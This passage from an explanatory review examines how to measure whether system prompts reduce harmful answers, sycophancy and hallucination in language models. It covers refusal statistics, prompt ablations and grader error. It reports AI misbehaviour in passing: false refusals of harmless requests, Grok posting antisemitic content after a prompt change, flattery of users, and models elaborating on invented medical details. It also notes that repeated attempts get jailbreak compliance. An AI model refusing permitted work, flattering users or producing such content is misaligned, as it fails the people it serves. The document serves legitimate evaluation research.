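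A lower cutoff can still be the right choice for a product where one harmful answer could be disastrous, even if it causes more false refusals. But a developer who lowers it for this reason is choosing which errors to accept, and saying that the model's judgement has improved is a separate claim.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, moving the cutoff alone will change $d'$ somewhat. The function $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, so testers usually add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total before calculating the rates. This correction noticeably affects the result when samples are small.

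### The largest test of safety prompts on judgement

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this analysis to system prompts. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with its own priority:

- answer directly where possible
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- answer only on sufficient evidence
- put higher-ranking instructions first
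- treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
- offer a safe form of help
- analyse harmful text without acting on it

Each prompt family had three levels of clarity. *Vague* prompts only name the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), *explicit* prompts also say when it applies, and *explicit with fallback* prompts add what to do in unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total. There was also a condition with no system prompt.

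They ran the prompts on 13 models and kept the requests fixed, so any difference in a model's responses between prompts comes from the prompt or from chance. To analyse refusals, they gave ten open models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as a refusal or one of five other behaviours, such as compliance or a clarifying question, without seeing the request or the system prompt.

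The study measures effect size with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. Prompt family had an effect of 0.080 on $d'$ and 0.286 on $c$. Clarity had a statistically significant effect on $c$ (0.188) but not on $d'$ (0.014). The choice of model had far larger effects than either, at 0.914 on $d'$ and 0.942 on $c$.

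The average criterion was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower criterion under the latter. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, a shift of that size would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and false refusals from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also lowered the average criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

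The average $d'$ was 2.46 under the answering prompts, 2.25 under the evidence prompts and 2.28 under the clarification prompts. The largest gap, 0.21, reflects a smaller change in behaviour than the gap of 0.25 in $c$. Because $d'$ is the difference between two $z$ values, a change of 0.21 requires each to move by only about 0.1 in opposite directions, whereas a change of 0.25 in $c$ requires both to move by 0.25 in the same direction. The direction of the differences in $d'$ also varied between models.

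Part of the gap in $d'$ may come from the counting rule, which treats every response except a flat refusal as a failure to refuse, including a clarifying question or an offer of safe help. Clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% over the whole study. A model that responds to a harmful request by asking what the user intends has not yet done any harm, but counting that response as a miss lowers $d'$. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore describe $d'$ as a measure of how refusals separate the requests, not of whether the model recognises harm.

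The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests in the refusal analysis. All 13 models shared a set of 28 requests, 20 harmless and eight harmful, so one harmful request changes the refusal rate on harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted every model to those 28, prompt family still had a larger effect on $c$ (0.215) than on $d'$ (0.060). The gap was wider when they used only the ten open models and all 850 requests (0.360 against 0.063). The main result therefore does not depend on the small samples, but the evidence for it comes mostly from open models.

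The automatic grader is another weak point. One person labelled 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the grader on 72, or 68.6%. The grader matched 18 of the 21 responses that the person labelled as refusals, but only five of the 27 labelled as safe help. It labelled six of the other 22 as refusals, and such errors directly affect $H$ and $F$. Nobody checked the labels for the ten open models in this way.

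Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the models without a system prompt but left that condition out of the analysis that produced the effect sizes, because it has no level of clarity. The effect sizes therefore compare safety prompts only with one another, which is the most important gap for someone choosing a mitigation. The study also had no control prompt of matched length. Its vague prompts are each one short sentence and most of its fallback prompts are two or three longer ones, so the effect of clarity might partly be an effect of length. Even so, the study is good evidence that when one safety prompt produces more refusals than another, the first explanation to consider is a lower criterion.

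### Ablations of prompts in real products

Deployed prompts combine many instructions, and most of what is known about their parts comes from the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model without a system prompt to the model in the Claude app, which has one. In the app, the model handled 98.54% of harmful requests without assisting harm, up from 96.34%, and refused 0.47% of harmless requests, up from 0.09%. These figures give a $d'$ of 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, while the criterion $c$ falls from 0.66 to 0.21. The criterion also falls for each of the three other models with figures for both settings. $d'$ rises slightly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and falls for Claude Fable 5, whose false refusals without the prompt (0.01%) are too rare to give a reliable value.

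This is the pattern that Gupta and Tanwisuth found, at much lower error rates, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic counts a safe redirection of a harmful request as a success, so the first percentage is not strictly a refusal rate. The figures without a system prompt also pool runs with and without extended reasoning, whereas the app always uses it, so some of the change may come from the reasoning.

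Comparing a whole prompt with no prompt also cannot show which lines made the difference. Before release, Anthropic added instructions on self-harm to the app's prompt, such as to avoid naming methods and to keep responses concise where appropriate. In long conversations about self-harm, the model behaved appropriately 69% of the time without a system prompt and 90% of the time in the app, with a margin of nine points on each figure. The new instructions may well be responsible, and Anthropic wrote that the prompt meaningfully reduced the problems those instructions addressed. To show how much they contributed, it would have to publish results for the app's prompt without them.

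xAI did look for individual lines after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages in July 2025. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company ran "multiple ablations" and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and be engaging. Two of these are ordinary style instructions, so an ablation confined to the part of a prompt labelled "safety" would have missed them. The statement gives no rates. Outsiders cannot tell whether each line did damage alone or whether, as with the dependent pair above, it took all of them.

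The best-documented case concerns quality rather than safety. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal tests had shown no sign of harm from the line. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after release.

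The same line therefore looked harmless or harmful depending on what the testers measured. Anthropic's account doesn't name the evaluation or report how much its score varies between runs. When a company runs many evaluations, one may drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also wrote that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and removing single lines cannot test that explanation. The company has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt, and to continuing to ablate individual lines.

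Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old instructions had conflicted with users' requests or with other files the model reads. For example, one request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Because this ablation removed a large block, it supports a conclusion only about the block's overall effect on coding. Lines that helped and lines that hurt may have cancelled out, and the article gives no results for refusals or other safety measures.

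In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that a tweak to the system prompt improves the output. Cat Wu said they could not, though they do a lot to make sure performance doesn't get worse. Wu added that only the most advanced models get a shortened prompt, while older ones still run with the full text.

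## How much data does a claimed improvement need?

Some of any measured difference is luck, so a tester has to estimate how much a score varies between runs. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a drop like the 3% one in Anthropic's test of Claude Code is large. The same is true of the hypothetical claim that a sentence cuts sycophancy from 30% to 20%.

The result of a mitigation test depends partly on four sources of chance variation: which items the tester used, how the model happened to answer on that run, how the mitigation was worded, and who or what graded the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much each source of this kind contributes to a result's uncertainty. The usual error bars cover only variation between items or between runs. Adding items narrows those bars but doesn't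 reduce the error from wording and grader, so a large test can give a precise but inaccurate estimate.

### Repeated answers or new items

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a refusal depends on the *seed*, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request with five seeds at four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%.

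Some of these flips came from the grader, Haiku. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, but Haiku labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Other flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Counting those two as the same label reduced the share of requests that flipped at least once in the 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. Even so, a single run is a poor guide to how a small model will treat a given request. Larsen did not test large models, which may be more consistent.

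The obvious response is to ask each item several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper that brought much of this statistics to language models, shows how far that helps. For $n$ items with $K$ answers each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the items differ in their underlying rates, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much answers to the same item vary. Collecting more answers per item shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both.

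In Miller's example, the underlying rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives $V_{\text{items}} = 1/12$ and $V_{\text{answers}} = 1/6$. Suppose a tester collects 200 answers. Asking 200 items once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.5 percentage points, while asking 20 items ten times each gives 7.1 points. Even with unlimited answers per item, the standard error for 20 items would be 6.5 points. A tester who asks 20 items ten times each but treats all 200 answers as independent will report a standard error of about 3.5 points when it is actually 7.1.

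Repeating questions is more useful in comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between answers to the same question usually outweighed variation between questions, because similar models do badly on the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers lowered the smallest statistically significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. An ablation compares a model with itself, so it may well benefit too. Wang's data come from tests with right answers, though, and nobody has shown the same for flattery or refusals. Adding new questions is still better than repeating old ones when both take the same resources.

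### The 30%-to-20% claim on 200 items

Say that the company tested its sentence on 200 items and got one answer per item in each condition. If it had used two separate groups of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} = 0.043$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. The sentence probably has some effect, but the data are compatible with a negligible benefit and with one nearly twice as large as claimed.

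The company can do better without collecting anything, because it ran both conditions on the same items:

| | Sycophantic with the sentence | Not sycophantic with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophantic without it** | 30 | 30 (fixed) |
| **Not sycophantic without it** | 10 (broken) | 130 |

The sentence fixed 30 items and broke 10, and the other 160 came out the same both times. With $b$ items fixed and $c$ broken, the paired standard error is

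$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{40 - 2}}{200} = 0.031$$

The interval narrows to about 4 to 16 points, but this can't be calculated from the two percentages alone. If the sentence had fixed 20 items and broken none, the percentages would be the same but the interval would be about 6 to 14 points. A paper should therefore report the counts of fixed and broken items, which also show developers whether the sentence causes new failures.

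The same quantities tell a tester how many items to collect. Miller gives a formula for this, which for one answer per item in each condition reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V_{\text{diff}}}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth finding and $V_{\text{diff}}$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual 5% significance level. In the table above, $V_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.19, so a true effect of 10 points needs about 150 items. If a fifth of items keep changing in one direction or the other, 5 points need about 620 and 3 points about 1,740. Many prompt mitigations plausibly have effects of that size, and a test with 200 items will usually miss them.

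### Adding the wording

The interval of 4 to 16 points applies only to the exact wording tested, and a claim about the instruction in general needs a wider one. Suppose the true effect varies across paraphrases with a standard deviation of 6 points. Testing ten paraphrases then gives a standard error of $6/\sqrt{10} = 1.9$ points from wording alone. If the standard error from items stays at 3.1 points and the two errors are independent, the total is $\sqrt{3.1^2 + 1.9^2} = 3.6$ points, and the interval widens to about 3 to 17 points.

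With only one wording, the total error is 6.7 points and the interval runs from −3 to 23. Ten times as many items would only narrow the interval to about −2 to 22.

A tester usually has to estimate the 6 points from the same few paraphrases, so the estimate is imprecise. In Messing's simulations with about three wordings, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 80% to 90% of the time. Correcting for this requires wider intervals or, better, more wordings.

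Paraphrasing a test item adds less evidence than writing a new one, because a model that flatters the user in one version will often do so in the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, along with all their paraphrases, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of those results gives the error. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which ignores the grouping.

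### The best of eleven

All these intervals assume that the company tested only one sentence. Suppose it tried 11 useless sentences, measured each with a standard error of 3 points, and announced the best. The largest of 11 random draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.59 on average, so the best sentence will look about 4.8 points better than the baseline on average. The chance that at least one of the 11 will look significantly better is 24%. These figures assume independent errors, but comparing every sentence with the same baseline run makes the errors partly shared, which reduces the average excess somewhat.

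Real candidates differ in quality, and then some of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for the best-measured of $K$ candidates as

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.59 for 11). If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 3 points, then $\sigma$ is 4.2 and $h^2$ is one half. The winner will measure about 6.7 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will disappear on new items.

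Selection can mislead even with a single candidate, if a team keeps a change only when it seems to help. A sentence that makes sycophancy 3 points worse, again measured with a standard error of 3, will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, by the same paper's calculation, the measurement is too favourable by 4.6 points on average, so the team adds a harmful sentence to the product with an apparent average benefit of 1.6 points.

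This can happen without bad faith, and some papers on prompting do report the best variant, as with EmotionPrompt, a set of emotional appeals to the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias arises even though the model learns nothing from the test data. The researcher introduces it by choosing the prompt that fits that data.

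The remedy is to choose the sentence on one set of items and measure its effect on another. A sentence that has no effect but scored best by chance will then show no gain on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets. A handful of items are for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result. The guidance also recommends that testers record every setting they tried and discarded, so that readers can work out how much selection took place.

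Those percentages suit a large benchmark. With 200 items, holding out a quarter leaves 50 for the final test, and the paired interval for the sycophancy claim widens to about −2 to 22 points. According to the guidance, the split is a rule of thumb and absolute numbers matter more. A company with 200 items would do better to tune on 50 and test on 150, or to write more items.

### When no failures appear

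Jailbreak tests often end with no successful attacks, and the formulas above then give a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A better question is how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

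If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. No failures in 300 trials is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million such requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, so asking 30 requests ten times each does not count as 300 trials. The test requests also have to resemble those the product will receive, and attackers choose theirs because they work. Attackers can also repeat a request that fails. Among requests that a model complied with at least once in 20 runs, Larsen estimated that the median request needed only two tries to get compliance.

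### When the grader is wrong

A finding of zero failures also depends on how reliably the grader detects them. If the grader detects only half of failures, finding none in 300 trials is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2%.

Two numbers describe a grader that answers yes or no. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of truly sycophantic responses that it flags, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the grader will report on average

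$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model graders:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Correcting for its errors changes the reported 30% to $(0.30 - 0.05)/0.80 = 31.3\%$ and the reported 20% to 18.8%. The true reduction is 12.5 points, larger than the announced 10. A grader with the same error rates in both conditions shrinks the measured difference because some of its labels are wrong.

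But a mitigation can change the style of the responses, which can change how often the grader makes errors. If the sentence only made the model flatter more subtly, the true rate could stay at 31.3% while the grader's sensitivity dropped from 85% to 53%. The reported rate would still fall from 30% to 20%. To rule this out, people have to label a sample of responses from each condition, and the tester has to estimate the grader's errors separately for each.

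Estimating those errors adds uncertainty. If sensitivity and specificity are each estimated from 100 human labels, the standard error of the 20% figure rises from 2.8 points to 4.3, according to the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper. With few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the grader is then close to guessing.

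Rare failures are the hardest to measure. The grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared pairs of review comments, had a specificity of 96.8%, so it would flag about 3.2% of cases even if none were genuine. If it flags a smaller share than that, the corrected estimate is zero. A jailbreak test with such a grader cannot distinguish a 1% failure rate from zero unless people check the flagged responses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) formalizes the test by adjusting the pass mark for the grader's estimated error rates so that an unsafe model seldom passes.

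Graders can be much less accurate on attacks than in these examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four open models. Only 1,437 were labelled harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Because one grader had already flagged every response in the set, the result is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary refusals. It matters for attacks that make thousands of attempts per request, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. One such attack had the highest reported success rate on a small Gemma model but the lowest after correction for grader errors.

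Averaging several graders reduces the error from random disagreement. Messing had three models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark, with five wordings of the grading instructions and eight repeats. Disagreement between graders about particular responses made up 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions about 4%. The 4% doesn't measure how much the wording of a mitigation matters. Three graders with three wordings and no repeats would take nine gradings per response and cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single grading. The full design took 120 gradings per response and would gain only another 3%. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the graders share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

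### One model for all the sources

Adding up separate errors by hand becomes awkward when every item appears under several wordings and several graders. A *hierarchical* or *mixed* model estimates them together. For a mitigation, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + u_i + g_j + T(\beta + v_i + w_k)$$

where $P$ is the probability that grader $j$ labels the response to item $i$ sycophantic, and $T$ is 1 with the mitigation and 0 without it. The terms $u_i$ and $g_j$ allow for items that invite flattery and for severe graders. The average effect is $\beta$, while $v_i$ and $w_k$ let that effect differ between items and between wordings. If the $w_k$ vary widely around a small $\beta$, the benefit belongs to particular sentences more than to the instruction.

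The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends considering mixed models in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces that publication, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Tests of 22 AI models showed that two of them can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For the wider population, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. Most claims about a safety prompt concern the wider population, because a deployed prompt has to handle conversations that were not in the test.

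Official guidance does not yet directly cover tests of prompt-based safety mitigations. NIST released AI 800-2, its companion document on running benchmarks, as a draft for comment in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote mainly about capability tests and left out refusal testing and tests of how models tend to behave. Its advice on separate data, planned sample sizes and human checks of graders is easy to apply to mitigations, but testers have to decide how many wordings and graders they need. To inform that decision, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, which takes about 180 calls and costs less than a dollar, to find the largest source of error before paying for the full test.

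## Do prompts that reduce hallucination keep working under test?

Most prompts against hallucination either have the model check and revise its own answer or tell it to be cautious or to decline when it does not know. Self-checking brought little or no benefit when an independent team tried it on chemistry questions in 2026. Instructions to be cautious or decline have done better, greatly reducing hallucination on several models, but few tests measure how many good answers are lost as a result.

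### Self-checking in 2023

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known self-checking method. Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City. The model then goes through four steps:

1. It drafts a list, which wrongly includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
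3. It answers each question (Chicago).
4. It writes a new list that takes those answers into account.

In the stronger versions of the method, the model answers the questions without seeing its draft, so it cannot copy the draft's mistakes. This can work because models often get a fact right when asked about it directly but wrong in a longer answer. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly.

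On 56 list questions of this kind, the best version raised the share of names that were correct from 17% to 36%. The average answer had fewer wrong names (0.68, down from 2.95) but also fewer correct ones (0.38, down from 0.59). Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, though it is more than a third.

Fewer correct facts were lost in biographies. The share of facts that an automatic checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that the number of correct facts per biography fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while the number of wrong ones fell by half. On 418 questions with several-part answers, the model gave more of the correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so the method can do more than delete doubtful claims.

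The paper also did a form of ablation by comparing versions of the method. For biographies, the score was 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its questions in a single prompt that included the draft, and 63.7% when it answered each question separately. An extra step that compared every answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%. However, no condition used the same number of extra model calls for something other than checking. All the Chain-of-Verification results also come from one model, which is now several generations old.

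### An independent test on chemistry questions

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They used 528 prompts about chemical compounds and materials, and fixed the prompts, answer key and grading program before grading any answers. The table covers answers giving a compound's molecular formula, a crystal's space group (a standard label for its symmetry) or a material's formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements). Each figure is the share of answers that were wrong, counting only those in which the grading program found a value.

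| Method | Formula errors | Space-group errors | Formation-energy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 21.7% | 5.8% | 31.3% |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of plain | within 1 point of plain | 38% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 18.8% | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| Database check | 4% | no significant change | 24% |

In self-critique, the model criticises its answer and revises it without separate verification questions. The database check combines prompting with a program that extracts the value from the model's answer and looks it up in a reference database. If the values differ, the program gives the model the reference value and asks again.

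Chain-of-Verification took four model calls per question and left most errors in place. Polat and colleagues describe the formula result as essentially unchanged and give no confidence interval for the 2.9-point drop. The plain-question figure comes from 451 graded answers, so its margin of error is about four points either way, and the drop could be due to chance or a small real benefit.

About a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers on formation energy used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread, which made the method look worse than it was. The 29.5% in the table includes a correction for this. Polat and colleagues did not make the same correction for self-critique, so some of its apparent harm may be a grading error too.

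Grading errors can also make a method look better than it is. In another test, on physical constants, the database check seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. The team then reviewed every flagged answer and found that about 23 of the 29 original "errors" were correct values in scientific notation that the grading program had misread. When asked again, the models had restated the same values in a form the program could read. With a better program, accuracy was 95.0% before the check and 95.7% after it. Any method that asks the model a second time can seem to improve accuracy when it has only changed the formatting.

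The chemistry test is a conceptual replication, because its models and questions differ from those of 2023. Much of the original gain on lists and biographies came from removing wrong items, and an answer consisting of one formula has no items to remove. The new result is therefore good evidence that self-checking does not fix isolated facts that a model gets wrong, but weaker evidence about long answers. Rerunning the list and biography tasks on current models would test self-checking on long answers more directly.

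### Why a second look cannot supply a missing fact

Polat and colleagues give a formula that shows what any check-and-revise method needs. If $e_0$ is the error rate before the check, the rate after it is

$$e_1 = e_0\,(1 - r_d\,r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\phi\,\rho$$

Here $r_d$ is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and $r_p$ is the share of those flagged answers that the revision corrects. The second term accounts for correct answers that become wrong. In it, $\phi$ is the share of correct answers that the check flags, and $\rho$ is the share of those flagged answers that the revision makes wrong.

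Suppose a hypothetical model gets 30% of its answers wrong. Its check flags half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones, and revision makes a tenth of the flagged right answers wrong. If a database supplies the correct value and revision repairs 90% of the flagged errors, the error rate falls to 17.9%. If the model relies on its own memory and repairs only 10% of them, the error rate falls only to 29.9%.

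The chemistry results fit this explanation. When given a reference value, the models corrected 80% to 97% of flagged errors, depending on the kind of answer. The database check did little for formation energy because it caught only 19% of the wrong values. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged an answer when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Detection rose to about 94% where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector supplied no reference value, and only 46% of the answers it sent back were correct after revision. It also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

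Database lookup had an advantage in this comparison because the answer key came from the same databases. External information also helps only when it is available. A simpler setup looked up every compound by name and gave the model whatever it found. It found all 141 molecules and cut formula errors to 0.2%. For the formation-energy questions, it found only 23 of the 101 materials. The error rate there stayed near the baseline, and more than half of the responses contained no value the program could grade.

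Other researchers describe the same limit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that audit code, summarises earlier work as showing that models generally fail to correct their reasoning without external feedback and may make it worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when the model can check them only against its own knowledge.

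Self-checking is more likely to work when the model already has the information. This was true of the 2023 list questions, where the model could often give a birthplace that it had ignored in its list, and of some chemistry questions. When Polat and colleagues drew eight answers per question and kept the top-ranked one, formation-energy errors fell to 21%, lower than with the database check. Their explanation is that a model may have seen a value in training but recall it unreliably, so one of the eight samples contains it. For rare formulas that the model never learned, the samples scatter across wrong values. The method took eight model calls per question, twice as many as Chain-of-Verification.

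A review step does not always help, even when the prompt contains the information the model needs to check its answer. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had three models turn written requirements into software diagrams. Adding rules against known kinds of error to the prompt raised the average quality score by 4.0 points. A later review, which checked the diagram's code against the model's reasoning, gave no consistent further benefit, but with only 13 test cases, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

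### Warning the model about false details

Disagreement between samples can be a reason for a model to decline to answer, although it doesn't reveal the right formula. A request for caution is therefore easier for the model to meet than a request for correction, which requires a fact it lacks.

The largest test of a simple warning comes from medicine. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. Six models answered under default settings, with a mitigation prompt, and at temperature zero. Medical Economics (2025) describes the prompt as a one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies.

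The caution lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, going from 53% to 23%, so the other five models averaged about 69% before and 48% after. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, as one would expect if the models' most likely response was to accept the invented detail.

A mitigation prompt had a larger effect in a later test on GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) again inserted one fabricated detail into clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs by default, more often than GPT-4o had. With a single mitigation prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%. That is an 88% reduction, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, though the comparison between models assumes that both studies used the same prompt. The GPT-5 study tests a mitigation prompt on another model, but it is not an independent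 replication because the two studies share their first and last authors.

Neither result shows that the models got better at spotting invented details. All 300 cases contained a false detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. A doctor using the same prompt will mostly enter real findings, some of them rare, and the prompt might make the model question those too. To measure this, testers would have to run the prompt on matching cases that replace the invented detail with a real one. The test is also artificial. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, says it does not mimic real use because it relies on deliberate misrepresentation.

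### Telling the model to abstain

An abstention instruction goes further than a caution by telling the model to give no answer when it lacks the evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested one on 50 questions with three OpenAI models. Ten questions came with enough text to answer them. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain. These had no answer in the text, two sources that contradicted each other, on-topic text that lacked the answer, or pressure to sound confident.

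| Model | False answers without the instruction | False answers with it | Answerable questions declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |

These are large effects, but the mix of questions favours abstention. A program that declined every question would have given no false answers and scored 80% overall, compared with 70% for GPT-4o without the instruction. The test also cannot show whether the instruction causes needless abstentions rarely or too often to be usable, because the observed one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

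A second test used 100 questions with no accompanying text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one from memory. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. This measures instruction-following more than truthfulness. The baseline is also uninformative, because a response counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", and nothing prompted the models to use that word without the instruction. The models can still be compared with each other, since all three received the same instruction, and the oldest followed it much less reliably. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found a similar pattern, with abstention clauses helping powerful models more than small ones.

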